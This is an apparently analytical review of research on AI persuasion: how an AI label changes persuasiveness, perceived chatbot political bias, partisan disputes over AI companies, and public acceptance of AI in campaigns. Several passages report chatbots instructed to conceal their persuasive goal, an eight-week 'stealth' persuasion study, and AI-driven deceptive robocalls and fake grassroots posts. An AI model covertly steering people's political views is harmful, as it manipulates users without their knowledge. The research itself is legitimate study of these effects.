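The larger problem is that the figure of 13.76 excludes the 87 participants who doubted that their partner was human. They made up roughly a third of that condition, and about 182 participants remained. There was no reason to exclude similar people from the AI condition, so it still included participants who would have seen through the deception if they had faced it.

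A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose the AI group contained the same mix, with 68% trusting people and 32% suspicious ones. Its average effect is then:

7.88 = 0.68 × (effect on trusting people) + 0.32 × (effect on suspicious people)

If the label made no difference to anyone, the trusting people in the AI group should have shifted by 13.76 points, like those in the human group. For the average to fall to 7.88, the suspicious people would have had to move 4 to 5 points in the opposite direction. That seems unlikely, so the exclusions probably don't explain the whole difference. But if the suspicious people hadn't moved at all, the trusting ones would have shifted by about 11.6 points, and the source effect among them would be only about −2 points, which an experiment of this size can't reliably distinguish from zero.

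Ballot and colleagues compared the people they excluded with those they kept. The two groups were similar in age, education and initial confidence in the conspiracy theory. They differed somewhat in gender, but the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for this. None of these checks measured how trusting people were, which is the difference that matters here.

The two conditions also differed in more than the label, because people in the human condition heard a backstory, for example that the exercise would help train journalists to discuss complicated topics. Someone who thinks they are helping a trainee may be more generous than someone debating an anonymous stranger, so the story may account for some of the 5.88 points.

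### Why the findings disagree

| Study | Subject | Format | Human label | Effect of the AI label compared with the human one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Little-debated policies | Written text | Policy expert | −1.04 out of 100, not significant |
| Chen and colleagues | Immigration | Dialogue | Unspecified human | 0.00 on a five-point scale |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other dubious beliefs | Dialogue | "Expert" | No significant difference |
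| Goel and colleagues | False or unsupported beliefs | Dialogue | Fellow respondent who disagreed | No significant advantage |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Dialogue | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | −5.88 out of 100, significant |

None of these experiments found that people believed an argument more because it came from an AI. Yet Lu, Tormala and Duhachek found that people thought an AI was less biased than a human making the same unwelcome argument. The findings probably conflict mostly because Lu and colleagues mainly measured what people thought of the source, while the other experiments measured what people believed.

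*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a misleading article influenced participants' reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Warning people in advance about AI-generated information lowered their general trust in such information but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. The title of a 2025 paper, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects*, describes a similar pattern.

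However, Ballot and colleagues measured confidence in a conspiracy theory on the same kind of scale as Boissin and colleagues, so the choice of outcome can't explain why they disagree.

Ballot and colleagues suspect that the topic is responsible. People are particularly wary of algorithms when their health is at stake, and a belief about a vaccine they might take is more personal than one about the Kennedy assassination. In Landrum and colleagues' (2026) research on health advice, people still found licensed clinicians more credible than AI. But those who were sceptical of medical authority were sometimes more favourable to the AI, and a sample of people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine should include many such sceptics. The smokers in Chang and colleagues' experiment were also reading about their own health, and the label did not affect their intention to quit. Health may be part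 of the explanation, but it is clearly not enough by itself. Political division is not a sufficient explanation either, since the label made no difference on immigration.

Differences between the human comparators may also explain the results. If expertise were what mattered, the AI should have done better against the students and trainees in Ballot and colleagues' study than against the policy expert in Boissin and colleagues' study, but the opposite happened. The human's apparent motives fit the results somewhat better. ChatGPT did about as well as the fellow respondent in Goel's study, who was openly an opponent, whereas a student or trainee in a communication exercise has no obvious cause to promote. However, this explanation only works if participants saw the "expert" as less impartial than a student, and nobody measured that.

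A label may matter more in a dialogue than in a single text, because only in a dialogue can someone feel pressed or judged by the other side. A 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, summarised by Chang and colleagues, offers a little support. Across 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing attitudes. AI had more influence than humans on people's behaviour in one-way communication, such as a newscast, but not in two-way conversation. Both experiments in which the human label helped used dialogue, but so did two that found no difference, which means the format can't be the main reason the results conflict.

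The year of data collection is harder to rule out. Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and people may have grown warier of chatbots since, as Ballot and colleagues suggest. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) uses data from the last week of July 2026, when 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without any label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. After adjustment the difference was 0.06 points, and the researchers could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

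This is good evidence that people in 2026 can still be open to arguments from a machine. It is weaker evidence about how much an argument's source affects its persuasiveness, because 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI, with or without the label, and no group had a conversation partner presented as human. The researchers also chose issues on which earlier participants had been relatively easy to persuade.

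Finally, the experiments differed in how convincingly they presented a human. Ballot and colleagues took great care over this, even running the study only during office hours. Boissin and colleagues used the word "expert" and kept the participants who had doubts. A label has little effect on people who don't believe it, so disbelief would shrink any difference that Boissin's team measured. If the true effect was −5.88 and only the 45% who clearly wrote about a human had believed there was one, the measured difference would be about −2.6. That is close to the smallest difference that the experiment could have distinguished from zero, judging by the precision of its other comparisons. If two thirds had believed it, the difference would have been about −4, which the experiment would probably have detected.

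The most likely explanation is that a speaker labeled as AI is slightly less persuasive than a human whom people find sincere, perhaps by a couple of points out of 100. Ballot and colleagues probably measured a larger difference because they used a persuasive backstory and a health topic, and because their human-label group lacked its most suspicious members. Researchers could check this by using the same backstory for health and non-health conspiracy theories and reporting the results for everyone assigned to each label, including those who didn't believe it.

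### Why arguments leave little room for the label

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why labels matter so little, although the study was not designed to test them. AI systems and humans, including champion debaters, tried to change British people's minds about policy. The AI systems beat every group of humans. They also wrote much more, averaging 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters.

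The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the 13 groups of persuaders. Once the researchers took the number of claims into account, AI and human persuaders did not differ significantly. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared.

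If people's opinions depend mostly on how many reasons they receive, labeling the same reasons as coming from an AI would have little effect. This is only partly reassuring, because the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were evidently relying on the content without having checked it.

However, the source can still matter when people read the full argument. Hovland and Weiss's students read whole articles, and the name at the end still made a large difference. But those names included Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, which the students trusted to very different degrees. Most people see a much smaller difference in trustworthiness between "an expert AI model" and "a policy expert". The AI label may have little effect partly because it gives people little reason to trust or distrust the message.

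Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group saw both the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, the methods it would use and an order to conceal its goal. Their opinions shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as with the AI label alone. They also found the conversation more manipulative and mentally argued back more. The order to conceal the goal would put many people off by itself, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that a speaker wants to persuade. But it shows that information about a speaker can matter a great deal in a conversation full of arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings about partisan bias gave people the same sort of information about whose side the speaker was on, and also made ChatGPT less persuasive.

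All of these effects come from texts and conversations that researchers assigned to people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot insert arguments about universal basic income into people's ordinary use of it for eight weeks. 40% of the people in this stealth group never encountered the topic. Opinion moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single assigned conversation, so a label that removed nearly half of the stealth effect would make a difference of less than 0.02 standard deviations.

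### An endorsement without an argument

In every experiment so far, participants had arguments to consider, but political endorsements often come without any. A voter who sees "ChatGPT backs Measure 4" on a leaflet learns only that a chatbot supposedly supports the measure, so any effect must come from what the voter thinks of the chatbot.

There seems to be no published experiment comparing an AI's political endorsement, given without reasons, with the same endorsement from a human. This is a serious gap, because the results for arguments can't simply be applied to endorsements. People who read an argument can judge its reasons with little need to know who gave them, while people who see only an endorsement have almost nothing but the label to go on.

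*Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labelling AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims they implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera was there, so learning that an AI made the image removes much of its value as evidence. An argument about drug imports is equally sound whoever wrote it, but an endorsement is more like a photograph because its value depends on its source.

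The closest experiments are about other kinds of advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which studies how people change their beliefs after AI recommendations, discusses data that Vodrahalli and colleagues published in 2022. Participants in that study did tasks that needed no special training and received the same advice, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. They adjusted their answers by similar amounts under both labels. This is some reason to expect that the label would also make little difference to political endorsements given without reasons. But party loyalty wasn't at stake in those tasks, and a voter deciding between two candidates can't look up the correct answer afterwards.

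*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) has a design that political researchers could borrow. Participants in South Korea chose a pension portfolio, saw a recommendation generated by a GPT model and could then revise their choice. Some saw only the recommended percentages, while others also read a short rationale. The comparison separates the effect of the recommendation from the effect of its rationale.

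A political version would need a human label as well. Participants would read either a bare endorsement of a ballot measure or the same endorsement with reasons, and the researchers would attribute it to an AI or to a person. The quantity of interest is how much the source effect changes when the reasons disappear:

[Y(bare, AI) − Y(bare, human)] − [Y(reasons, AI) − Y(reasons, human)]

If the result were clearly different from zero, the existing experiments would be a poor guide to AI endorsements. Gallegos and colleagues needed about 500 people per label to have a good chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Because this test would look for a 3-point gap between two such differences, it would need about twice as many people in each of four groups, or about 4,000 in all. It would need still more if it also included a group that saw no endorsement and the sources a chatbot would compete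 with on a real leaflet, such as a party, a trade union or the local newspaper.

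## What happens when people think the AI takes sides

A label such as "AI" or "policy expert" identifies the kind of speaker but not the speaker's politics. Outside an experiment, people may also have heard that ChatGPT is liberal, or that the president of OpenAI, the company behind it, gave millions of dollars to support Donald Trump. Either is a reason to discount what ChatGPT writes about politics. How much this matters depends on how many people consider chatbots neutral, and on how people react to a chatbot's arguments once they stop believing it is neutral.

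### How neutral people think chatbots are

Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* (2025) reports a poll of 1,000 American adults in June 2025. 39% said they would not describe generative AI, such as ChatGPT, as a "neutral" tool, 35% said they would, and 26% were unsure. The margin of error was 3.8 points, so the poll can't show which view is more common.

The wording makes this a question about technology in general, and neither answer mentions politics. Saying yes also meant accepting that everything depends on how people use the tool, while saying no meant accepting that it comes with assumptions however they use it. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is biased towards English speakers could therefore say no and still consider it fair to both parties.

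The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) found that in June 2026, 57% of American voters said they trusted AI "not very much" or "not at all" to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. But the question asked about accuracy and bias together, so a voter who thinks chatbots make things up at random would give the same answer as one who thinks they favour the Democrats.

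In a spring survey of 1,099 American adults, YouGov (2026) asked about accuracy and bias separately. It found that 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 32% trusted it that much to make unbiased decisions. If most people followed the machine heuristic, they would be expected to see impartiality as one of AI's strengths. But the word "decisions" may have made some people think of job applications or bank loans rather than politics.

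Suspicion of bias also partly reflects general distrust of AI. In Amaddio and colleagues' work on gun control, participants who trusted AI less thought the automated fact-checker was more biased, and their own position on gun control influenced that judgement more.

AI compares poorly even with politicians. CaucusAI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,892 registered voters about where to find accurate information on political candidates. Of these voters, 36% preferred information from the candidates themselves, 14% preferred answers from AI tools, 14% thought the two were equally accurate and 36% thought neither was accurate. Few sources have a larger stake in how candidates are described than the candidates themselves, so having nothing to gain evidently doesn't make voters trust AI much.

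People who use chatbots are more positive. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation interviewed some users in October 2025 and found that they generally trusted chatbots and distrusted the news media. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, quotes this finding and calls the users' trust misplaced. Polls of the general public also include many people who have no experience of the technology. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues found in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) that about half of American adults never use a chatbot.

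DiGiuseppe and Robison asked most directly about ChatGPT's politics, offering five answers that ranged from "a strong left-wing bias" to a strong right-wing one. Most participants who had seen no warning about bias had no strong opinion, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Participants answered just after three rounds of argument with ChatGPT, so their answers may not match what people think before a conversation.

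### Rating answers without knowing which model wrote them

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models. They had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs, without seeing the models' names, and judge which way they leaned. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were significantly biased towards Democratic views (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly every model's answer leaned left (Stanford GSB).

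Because the researchers hid the models' names, these ratings reflect the text, not the reputation of the company that made the model. The two can be very different. Hall describes a newer round of ratings, from late summer 2025, in Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*. People rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, although its owner, Elon Musk, campaigns against "woke" AI. They might have judged the same answers differently if they had known Grok wrote them.

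Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats and independents did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five major models. People rated Google's Gemini close to neutral in both rounds.

Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave the highest marks for quality to answers that seemed neutral, though each party's supporters rated answers that leaned their way higher than the other party's supporters did. In the first round, instructing a model to be neutral made its answers seem less left-leaning, especially to Republicans, and made users more satisfied. A company that wants customers from both parties therefore has a commercial reason to avoid taking sides.

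These preferences might not extend to questions of fact. Hall and his colleagues chose issues with no objectively correct answer, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. People who want a chatbot to give a balanced answer on the death penalty may still find a balanced answer about who won an election evasive.

The ratings are also more than a year old, and companies have replaced most of the models since. A *Washington Post* test of six newer models in June 2026 suggests that the leftward lean has persisted. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, and that Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the conservative platform Gab, also leaned left more often than not. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. The test classified the positions in the answers and did not ask readers how slanted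 they found them.

### Warning people that ChatGPT favours the other party

People who think a chatbot is biased may find it less persuasive for some reason other than the perceived bias, such as a general dislike of technology. Goel and colleagues measured how neutral participants already thought AI was, so they could not rule this out. DiGiuseppe and Robison instead changed people's beliefs about ChatGPT's neutrality by randomly assigning them to different warnings.

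In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers asked Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. They chose claims that didn't all suit the same party. Of the initial 2,414 people, 93% agreed at least moderately with one or more. The final sample of 2,144 people each discussed one such claim with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to persuade people of the economists' view without making up evidence.

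Just before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank waiting screen. Another quarter read a general caution that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts. The rest read one of two warnings that ChatGPT leaned towards the party they opposed. In the light version, the reason given to Republicans was that models learn from a lot of left-leaning material, including mainstream media and academic sources. Democrats read that models learn from a lot of right-leaning material, including cable news and posts on X.

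The heavy version added facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photograph of Altman with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of Altman with Trump.

DiGiuseppe and Robison measured agreement with the mistaken claim from 0 to 4, before and after the conversation.

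| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in agreement | Reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1.20 | |
| Light warning | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| Heavy warning | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

Both warnings also made ChatGPT significantly less persuasive than the general caution did. So it mattered that the supposed bias was against people's own party, and the results can't be explained by people becoming more careful after any reminder that AI makes mistakes.

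The information about Altman added little. The two warnings differ by only 0.07 points, which could easily be chance, so the claim about training data may account for most of their effect. The researchers also reworded that claim in the heavy warning, which makes the comparison less exact.

Complete changes of mind fell by more than the average change in opinion did. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the published version of the study, reports separately on people who had strongly agreed with the mistaken claim. Among those shown a blank screen, 34.4% ended up either not agreeing with the claim at all or choosing the economists' statement, compared with 22.1% of those shown the heavy warning, a drop of over a third.

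The warnings affected Democrats and Republicans about equally, as far as a sample of this size can show. They also made participants resist ChatGPT's criticism whether the mistaken claim was more popular with their own party or with the other, so participants weren't just defending a party position.

### Arguing back

People who distrust a speaker may stop listening, so DiGiuseppe and Robison checked 2,010 of the conversations to see whether participants who had read a warning wrote shorter replies or dismissed ChatGPT's evidence without answering it. They also checked whether these participants argued more.

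To measure how argumentative people were, the researchers had another language model read two conversations at a time and pick the one in which the participant argued more. They paired each conversation with 30 others at random, which produced about 60,000 comparisons, and calculated a score for each person much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. They measured dismissiveness the same way.

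People wrote more and argued more after the heavy warning. The researchers found little sign that participants had become more dismissive, though the measure of dismissiveness was less reliable. This pattern fits what psychologists call motivated reasoning, in which people work to find objections to conclusions they don't want to accept. The warning seems to have given participants a reason to do so.

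Arguing may not be what protected participants' opinions, since people who remain unconvinced for some other reason will also keep objecting. The extra arguing also changed ChatGPT's replies, so participants who had read a warning saw somewhat different arguments from those who hadn't, and the 28% reduction isn't due only to how they viewed the source.

### How much persuasion survives the loss of neutrality

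ChatGPT persuades people partly because they don't see it as an opponent, and a short warning was enough to remove that part of its influence. Ballot and colleagues similarly found that the speaker people rated as more neutral was also more persuasive. But even after the heavy warning, participants moved almost three quarters as far towards the economists' view as those who saw a blank screen, so most of ChatGPT's influence evidently came from the reasons it gave.

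That share may be a little too high. Everyone in the experiment talked to ChatGPT, so nobody knows how far opinions would have moved without a conversation. The researchers selected people because they agreed with a mistaken claim, and some of them had probably answered carelessly and would have agreed less the second time anyway. If this accounts for *r* points of the fall in every group, the heavy warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion:

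Share removed = 0.34 / (1.20 − *r*)

With *r* = 0 the share is 28%, and with *r* = 0.2 it is 34%. The warning would have removed more than half of the effect only if *r* were above 0.52, which seems high for a question that people answered twice in one sitting. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that most of the effect survived.

The AI's influence on opinion might be weaker in a more hostile political climate. The published paper cites a 2025 study by Kim on the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law. Factual information about the law shifted opinion by 6 percentage points under normal conditions, but by only 3 when the researcher first reminded people of their party loyalties and then presented the information rudely. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings were polite and didn't come from any particular politician.

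Scepticism about an AI accused of bias could fade over time. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured opinions right after a single conversation, but Hovland and Weiss found that scepticism about an untrustworthy source faded within four weeks. Outside a study, people may hear an accusation of bias weeks before they open a chatbot, although politicians can also repeat it.

Outside an experiment, people who think a chatbot is partisan can also avoid it. The heavy warning made participants less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (by 0.20 standard deviations), less supportive of politicians who use it to research policy (by 0.24), and less trusting of chatbots in general (by 0.10). ChatGPT can't persuade people who don't use it, so accusations of bias could reduce its influence by more than 28%.

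### How AI companies became a partisan issue

In the heavy warning, the researchers could truthfully present Altman as a supporter of either party because he had given money to both. Political campaigners can choose their facts in the same way.

On the right, the usual charge is that AI is "woke", and Trump has signed an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. In February 2026, he called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in a post quoted by Fox News. He was responding to Anthropic's refusal to lift all its safeguards on the military's use of Claude, which Axios' *Former Trump official* (2026) attributes to concerns about mass domestic surveillance and weapons that fire without human involvement. The dispute had nothing to do with how Claude answers political questions, but people who see such a post may well become suspicious of Claude's answers too.

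Vice President JD Vance has made the broader accusation that the people building AI will push their politics into every answer. In *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) objects that Vance appears to make an exception for Musk, the one builder who has been caught doing it.

Refusing to take sides doesn't necessarily protect a chatbot from these accusations. *Claude Plays Dumb on Alaska’s Two Sullivans Scheme Before IPO* (Ruiz, 2026), an article on the conservative site NewsBusters, criticised Claude for not saying definitively whether a Democrat endorsing a Republican was dirtier than Democrats reportedly recruiting a candidate with the same name as a sitting Republican senator. Most people in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study would probably have liked a balanced answer to that question, but Ruiz took it as evasion.

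Critics on the left have focused more on political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million in 2025 to a pro-Trump super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. He is also among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports light regulation of AI. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the money not go towards elections.

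AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026) uses federal filings up to 11 November and gives a lower total, with $36.0 million from groups that favour lighter regulation and $26.8 million from groups that favour stronger rules. These figures exclude money the groups passed on to other political committees.

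Both networks spend on both parties, with a separate arm for each. According to PaidForPolitics, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $19.7 million and its Republican arm spent $16.3 million. The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, lost that primary after Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him.

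Being associated with AI may have started to hurt candidates. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, whose opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races by late October, and cites observers who think the companies had noticed how unpopular AI had become. These voters seem to have objected to data centres and job losses, which are separate from any bias in a chatbot's answers.

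Brockman's donation to the Trump super PAC also helped start QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel ChatGPT. According to Futurism, its organisers also objected to the US immigration agency ICE using a recruitment tool powered by ChatGPT. The campaign began in January 2026 and grew quickly after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon at the end of February, during Anthropic's dispute with the military. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reported a claim of 1.5 million participants in early March. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) put the claim at four million by June, and an organiser later told the whistleblower organisation Psst.org that the campaign had reached 4.5 million.

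Most of these people have probably not cancelled anything. The campaign counts those who signed its petition or joined through social media. In the Psst.org interview *Raving Against the Machine*, the organiser estimated that the campaign had directly caused just over 200,000 cancelled subscriptions, fewer than one for every twenty participants. Psst.org had not verified this figure. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reports that removals of the app in the United States rose by 295% after the Pentagon deal, while downloads fell by 13%. The organiser put the rise in removals at almost 600%. Neither percentage shows how many people left, because neither source gives the usual number of removals.

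QuitGPT's organisers have since started a second campaign asking politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future. Its website, *Bleeding the Future*, calls the network the work of "ChatGPT & Palantir" and includes the question "Did ChatGPT Buy Your Rep?" The donors it names are individuals, including Brockman and a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Blaming the chatbot for its executives' donations makes the same connection as DiGiuseppe and Robison's heavy warning. It can also distract people from what the chatbot writes. QuitGPT's supporters object that OpenAI's president helps Trump, but most Americans who rated OpenAI's answers without seeing the name thought they leaned towards the Democrats.

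It is hard to tell how much these disputes have changed public opinion. Republicans hear more about "woke AI", but YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) found that they were more likely than Democrats to use AI and to expect it to benefit society. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier, the parties had not differed meaningfully.

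The companies' closeness to the Trump administration may be one reason for the new gap. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* mentions Musk's former role in the government and Amazon's $40 million licensing fee for a documentary about Melania Trump. But Gottfried and colleagues asked about responsible development, and Democrats could equally have been thinking of jobs or privacy. Trusting AI companies is also different from thinking their products are neutral. A Republican may believe that ChatGPT leans left and still be more comfortable with AI than a Democrat who thinks its answers are fair.

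## Whether people accept an AI as a participant in politics

A voter can find a chatbot's argument fair, and even change their mind because of it, while still thinking that no campaign should have used a chatbot to make it. Many voters would likewise object to a serving judge campaigning for a party, even if the judge was honest and well informed. Persuasion experiments tend to miss objections to the use of a chatbot because their participants have already agreed to read the message or talk to the chatbot.

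Researchers use the term "AI penalty" for cases where people judge a political practice more harshly because an AI carries it out instead of a person. Much of the evidence comes from Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch, who also ran the July 2026 experiment on labelling a persuasive chatbot.

### A campaigner or a chatbot from the other side

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, ran the same preregistered experiment in Britain in February 2026 and in the United States in March, with 1,800 people in each country. Participants named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then imagined that a campaign on the other side had contacted them, through a human campaigner for some and an AI chatbot for others. In the informational version, the campaigner or chatbot explained the campaign's position and answered questions. In the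 persuasive version, it used "persuasion techniques" and adapted its arguments to what the participant said.

Participants then rated the encounter on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how far each feature shifted the average rating, in points.

| Rating | AI instead of human (US / UK) | Persuasive instead of informational (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02 / −0.03 (neither significant) | −0.18 (not significant) / −0.23 |
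| Threat to freedom | 0.19 / 0.27 | 0.87 / 0.79 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Expected benefit | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
| Avoiding such campaigns in future | 0.38 / 0.50 | 0.42 / 0.56 |
| Distrust of the organisation | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.38 / 0.40 |

The AI penalty is largest for acceptability and distrust, at about 0.4 standard deviations. It is much smaller for perceived threat to freedom, at 0.11 in the US and 0.17 in the UK, whereas persuasive intent had an effect of about 0.5 on that measure. So people seem to dislike persuasive intent and AI involvement for partly different reasons. Attempts to change their minds provoke reactance. A chatbot provokes slightly more reactance than a human does, but people mostly object to it because they find it out of place.

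The statement "This kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate" directly expresses that second objection. Using an AI raised agreement with it by 0.37 standard deviations in the US and 0.36 in the UK, while persuasive intent raised agreement by 0.21 and 0.28. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the results in the table.

The true penalties may be somewhat larger. At the end of the survey, over 95% of people who had read about a chatbot remembered this, but only 65% of Americans and 61% of Britons who had read about a human did. Adjusting for this difference raises the American gap in acceptability from 0.58 to 0.92 points. The adjusted figure is probably too high, because it treats everyone who couldn't remember as unaffected by the description.

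### Why people were still willing to talk

Participants were no less interested in talking to a chatbot than to a human. The estimates rule out a drop in interest of much more than 0.2 points in either country.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that few people wanted to talk to an opposing campaign anyway, so willingness could not fall much further. Average willingness was 3.58 in the US and 3.80 in the UK, below the midpoint of 4. But persuasive intent did lower it in Britain, so some decline was possible. Chatbots may also appeal to people in a way that offsets their disapproval. British participants who habitually avoid political conversations responded relatively well to the idea of talking to one, perhaps because they expected less awkwardness. The American estimate was similar but fell just short of statistical significance.

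The same participants said they would be more likely to avoid or block campaigns that commonly used chatbots, a reaction a campaign would miss if it counted only conversations.

### Whether the two penalties add up

The researchers expected persuasive intent and AI to make each other worse, because a machine that tries to change minds might feel like manipulation by something with nothing at stake. They found no sign of this. In the US, the two penalties roughly added up. In the UK, they partly offset each other on four of the six ratings, including distrust of the organisation:

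- AI penalty when the outreach was informational: 0.63
- AI penalty when the outreach was persuasive: 0.33
- Interaction: 0.33 − 0.63 = −0.30

A persuasive chatbot raised distrust among Britons by about 0.88 points compared with an informative human. This combination produced the most distrust, but the increase was smaller than the 1.18 points expected if the penalties for using a chatbot and for trying to persuade had simply added up. People already trust a campaign less when it openly tries to convert them, so using a chatbot reduces their trust by a smaller amount.

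Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that Britons reject persuasive outreach more categorically than Americans do because British campaigns are shorter and more tightly regulated. This explanation may be unnecessary, since all six American estimates had the same direction as the British ones but weren't statistically significant.

In both countries, the AI penalty on acceptability was larger for informational outreach (0.68 and 0.65) than for persuasive outreach (0.48 and 0.45), so a campaign can't avoid the penalty by having its chatbot only give information. However, even the informational chatbot belonged to an opposing campaign. People might be more accepting of one run by an electoral commission or by a campaign they support.

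### AI in citizens' assemblies

The penalty also appears when the AI isn't arguing for anything. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,850 Germans in February 2025 about organised discussions in which citizens work through a policy question. Each participant read descriptions of six tasks, such as summarising contributions or keeping the tone civil, with three assigned to a human and three to an AI.

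Willingness to take part was 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) lower when an AI did the task, and expected quality was 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations) lower. Both differences are small. People objected particularly to AI summarising and organising arguments, which specialists consider one of its most promising uses. They were about as happy with an AI fact-checker as with a human one.

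People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI applied little or no penalty. General attitudes to technology made no difference, so the penalty was a reaction to AI in particular.

Here, unlike in the later experiment, AI did reduce willingness to take part. One possible reason is that each German participant read about both humans and AIs, which invites a comparison, while each participant in the outreach study read about only one. Another is that people join a citizens' assembly to be heard, and may feel less heard if a machine condenses their contribution. Neither study had people use an AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge that in 2024 research by Tessler and colleagues, people who had experienced AI-run facilitation were more satisfied with it than with human facilitation.

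### Disapproval without punishment

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, asked 1,199 Americans in April 2024 about 15 ways in which campaigns use AI. For nearly every use, most responses were that it violated campaign norms. The figure was 48% for deciding where to spend resources, 55% for writing, and 70% for flooding social media with fake grassroots support. It was 64% for automating interactions with supporters and volunteers, which the researchers classed as an ordinary campaign operation, and the same for deceptive robocalls. People apparently object to campaigns using AI to talk to people even when no deception is intended.

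Many Americans say they would view a candidate less favourably for using AI. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 2,505 Americans to imagine liking a local candidate's speech and then learning that the candidate had used AI to write it. Of these, 71% said they would feel less favourable towards the candidate, 25% said it would make no difference and 3% said they would feel more favourable. This was the most negative reaction to any of Pew's seven scenarios, which also included a song, a news article and a medical treatment. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports a milder reaction. In its May 2026 survey of 1,000 people, 44.7% said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI for materials such as websites, adverts and canvassing scripts.

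People are not good at predicting their own reactions, and an experiment by Jungherr and colleagues suggests that these answers overstate the damage. In June 2024, the researchers told some of 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents that candidates from one party had used AI deceptively. Partisans agreed that their own side had broken a norm, but neither they nor independents liked the party any less. A separate experiment found that reading about AI deception raised support for an immediate ban on developing powerful AI from 29% to 38%. People seem to have blamed the technology more than the politicians using it.

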